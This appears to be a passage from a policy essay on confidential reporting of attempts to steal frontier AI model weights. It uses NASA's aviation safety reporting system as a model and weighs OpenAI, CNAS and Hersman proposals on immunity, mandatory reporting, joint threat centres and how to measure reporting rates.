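The best-known system for confidential reports began after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other during the approach to Dulles airport. Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, notes that a United crew had a similar misunderstanding six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

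The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started a reporting programme in 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) reports that they remembered an earlier study of near-collisions and believed the FAA had manipulated or left out the data they supplied for it. In 1976 the FAA turned the work over to NASA, which cannot punish pilots.

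A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can report it to NASA on a form with a strip for the pilot's name and telephone number. Two analysts read the report within three days and can send out an alert if it describes an urgent hazard. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot as proof of having reported, keeping no copy. It also deletes anything else that would identify the people or companies involved, then adds the report to a public database.

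The FAA promises not to use these reports, or anything derived from them, to take action against anyone. It can still act if it learns of the violation in some other way. But FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that it won't impose a fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
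- the pilot reported within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

NASA tells people not to use the system to report accidents or crimes. If someone does, NASA forwards the report to the authorities with the sender's name attached.

By 2021 NASA had issued more than 6,800 safety alerts and notices, and the FAA knew of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. It is hard to tell how much immunity contributed, because the FAA offered immunity and anonymity, brought in NASA and won over the pilots' organisations at about the same time. The FAA had previously tried to run a similar programme itself for a year and received nothing, which suggests that who received the reports mattered a good deal.

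### Would this work for spies?

If Congress copied the aviation rules word for word, they would exclude every computer break-in, because breaking in is a crime. Congress could fix that by excluding only crimes committed by the reporting company, but the other difficulties are more fundamental.

Removing a pilot's name from a report hides the person well because there are hundreds of thousands of American pilots. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so if an anonymous report described the theft of an unreleased model from a cluster of 100,000 chips, people in the industry could probably guess the victim.

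Removing identifying details would also make the report much less useful. Hooey describes the aviation system as a way to learn why something went wrong, not who did it. The FBI needs to know who did it, and it finds out from the network addresses, account names and dates that an analyst would delete.

NASA can publish what it learns about aviation hazards in a newsletter and a searchable database. Publicizing a confusing runway sign doesn't change the sign, but a foreign intelligence service that reads about its own methods will change them. The most valuable information the government could give a developer in reply, such as which ministry is behind an account, will also often be classified.

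Immunity from regulators is also worth less to an American AI developer than to a pilot, who may lose a career over a suspended licence. The state fines are small, and a shareholder lawsuit could cost far more. Immunity would be a much bigger incentive in Europe, where fines can be far larger. Immunity from regulators also wouldn't have prevented the NSA's request to pause cryptography research, since an informal request isn't an enforcement action. To reassure a company that fears losing control of its work, the government would have to limit what it may ask for after a report as well as what it may punish.

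The aviation model fits some other events better. An engineer might discover that a storage system holding weights was open to the internet for a week, with no sign that anyone noticed. That engineer is in much the same position as the United crew in 1974. Other developers may have made the same mistake, and they can check their own systems without knowing who the engineer is.

### Would it protect careless companies?

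Under the FAA's original rules, one person's report protected everyone involved in the incident from discipline. In 1979 FAA head Langhorne Bond proposed ending this "blanket immunity" because the agency believed it couldn't enforce its rules properly. The president of a pilots' association called the plan "a return to ignorance", and Bond compromised after Congress took an interest. Today each person must file their own report to qualify for the waiver of penalties.

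Bond's objection applies more strongly to AI developers than to pilots. A pilot has little to gain from carelessness and could be hurt in a crash. A developer saves money every year that it puts off expensive security, and if someone steals its weights, much of the harm may fall on other people. If a prompt report cancelled the penalty, developers would have more reason to put off the spending.

Defenders of immunity can reply that it protects only the report, so regulators can still investigate the facts. This works in aviation because the FAA can also learn what happened from radar tracks and air traffic controllers. A state regulator has few other ways to find out what happened inside a developer's network, so a protected report might be its only evidence. Regular audits would help, and OpenAI's June plan includes an annual audit by an independent third party.

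Supporters of immunity for companies that report incidents can also argue that the regulator loses nothing, because it would never have heard of the incident otherwise. This is a good argument in cases of state espionage, which seldom becomes public, but a poor one when a newspaper is about to reveal a break-in, because the company could report it the night before and claim immunity.

The condition that a violation must be inadvertent is meant to exclude reckless people, but it would be hard to apply here. If the most capable state hackers got past Anthropic's safeguards, for example, they would be exploiting a weakness that the company had already admitted and continued to operate with. A regulator could waive penalties only for attacks that a company had never promised to stop, but that would reward companies for promising very little. The government would have to set a minimum itself,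 and OpenAI's October request for security requirements could at least provide one.

A sensible compromise would bar regulators from using a company's report against it, but let them use other evidence to punish the company for ignoring a known flaw, lying or breaking a security rule. Customers could still sue. OpenAI took a similar position in June. It wanted legal certainty for sharing but continued accountability for severe harm. Hersman would go further and offer relief from liability as an incentive to take part. Companies would have to show good faith, which Hersman doesn't define.

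### One address for every report

With a single recipient, a developer would not have to work out during a crisis which of several agencies to call. This would especially help a company without former FBI officials on its staff. But confusion is probably one of the weaker reasons for silence, and a single recipient could make companies more afraid to report. A company can now call the FBI without telling a regulator. If every report went to one office that passed it on to everyone, somebody would be more likely to use it against the company.

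The proposals differ on how much to centralise. OpenAI wants Congress to make the Commerce Department's AI centre the main federal institution for frontier safety and to replace state rules with national ones. CNAS would keep several channels. An industry forum would share signs of copying that companies need within hours, and a separate AI information-sharing centre, which the White House proposed in 2025, would cover wider threats. Hersman also advises against putting everything in one place and would fill only the gap in classified information.

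A common reporting form might provide most of the benefits of having a single agency receive all reports. The company would describe the incident once and mark which agencies could see each part. Any legal duty to notify a particular regulator would still apply.

### A duty to report attempts

A voluntary scheme can make honest companies look bad. If only one developer reports that hackers came close to its weights, customers may conclude that it has the worst security. If every developer has to report such attempts, a report reveals little about any one of them. A legal duty also helps a security chief make the case for reporting to executives who would rather keep quiet.

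*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm", which would include a failed theft. OpenAI's June proposal is narrower, because it refers to unauthorised access and to incidents involving deployed models. Read literally, the proposal might exclude a model still in development, which could be the one most worth stealing. The wording may just be loose, since OpenAI separately calls for rules to protect unreleased weights.

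The law would need a threshold, or CISA would be overwhelmed with reports of phishing emails. It could require a report when an intruder got past at least one of the barriers protecting the weights, or when someone tried to recruit or pressure an employee who had access to them. Companies wouldn't have to report emails like the ones OpenAI's filters stopped in 2024.

Reporting failed attempts should carry relatively little legal risk, because nobody has lost anything to sue over. A duty to report would still leave the risk of leaks, and it would do little about a company that never looks for intruders. A company that did find one might also stay silent and risk the fine, if fines were as low as California's.

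### Analysing threats together

The designs discussed so far mostly make reporting less dangerous. Hersman's centre is also meant to make it more rewarding, by giving companies intelligence that the government does not currently share. Analysts from companies and agencies would work with the same classified material, test models against real threats and write assessments. Companies and government would run the centre together and perhaps share its costs.

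Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines what the CIA, the FBI and other agencies know about terrorists. The comparison is limited because those agencies all work for the same government. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, and either might hesitate to describe a break-in to a board that includes the other. Hersman proposes that the centre combine anonymised data so that companies don't have to exchange it directly, but with so few companies, anonymity would be weak, as it would be in a copy of the aviation system.

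Two of the proposed protections could also keep companies from getting help. Hersman would bar punitive law enforcement based on shared data. If that applied to the spies as well as to the company, OpenAI couldn't have used the centre to get help with the recorder in its conference room and would have had to call the FBI separately. The bar should cover only action against whoever reports. Hersman would also keep identifiable user logs out of the centre. This protects ordinary customers, but a developer that wants to know who is behind a suspicious account has to tell someone which account it is.

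Security clearances are the main practical limit on what the centre could share. Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and include only US citizens, so the centre would rely on one-off briefings and "tear line" documents, which include a less secret version that officials can pass on. An engineer might be told to block something without learning why.

CNAS proposes a more modest plan. The NSA would help AI developers through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already shares mostly unclassified intelligence with defence contractors, and would arrange clearances for a few threat analysts at the largest companies. This could probably start sooner, and it would show whether the NSA has much to share before anyone builds a new institution. It wouldn't do much to fill the gap in biology.

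### How could anyone tell whether a design worked?

The share of victims who report an attack is a better measure of progress than the number of reports, which could rise just because there were more attacks. The FBI could calculate this share for the Hive ransomware gang because it had its own list of the gang's victims.

The NSA could do the same for AI developers. Suppose it learned of 20 intrusions in a year from foreign communications, and the victims had already reported four of them, a reporting rate of 20 percent. If companies reported 12 of the next 20 after a new protection came into force, the rate would have tripled, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. A rise from four to six would prove little. The agency could publish the rate without naming anyone, though the rate would cover only the kinds of intrusion the NSA can detect.

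Staged break-ins would test more directly whether companies report. CNAS wants the industry forum to hire hackers to probe its members' defences. With the consent of the board and the FBI, the same hackers could leave traces of a fake theft and record whether the company reported it and how many days that took.

The government should also test whether each design removes the fear it is meant to address. For protected reports, it could count how many later turned up in a lawsuit, an enforcement case or the press. For a joint centre, it could ask companies how often a warning from the centre led them to block something they hadn't already found.

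The seriousness of the reports matters as much as their number, because companies have tended not to report the worst attacks against them. A reporting scheme would fail if companies sent it hundreds of reports about crude phishing emails but left journalists to uncover the thefts.
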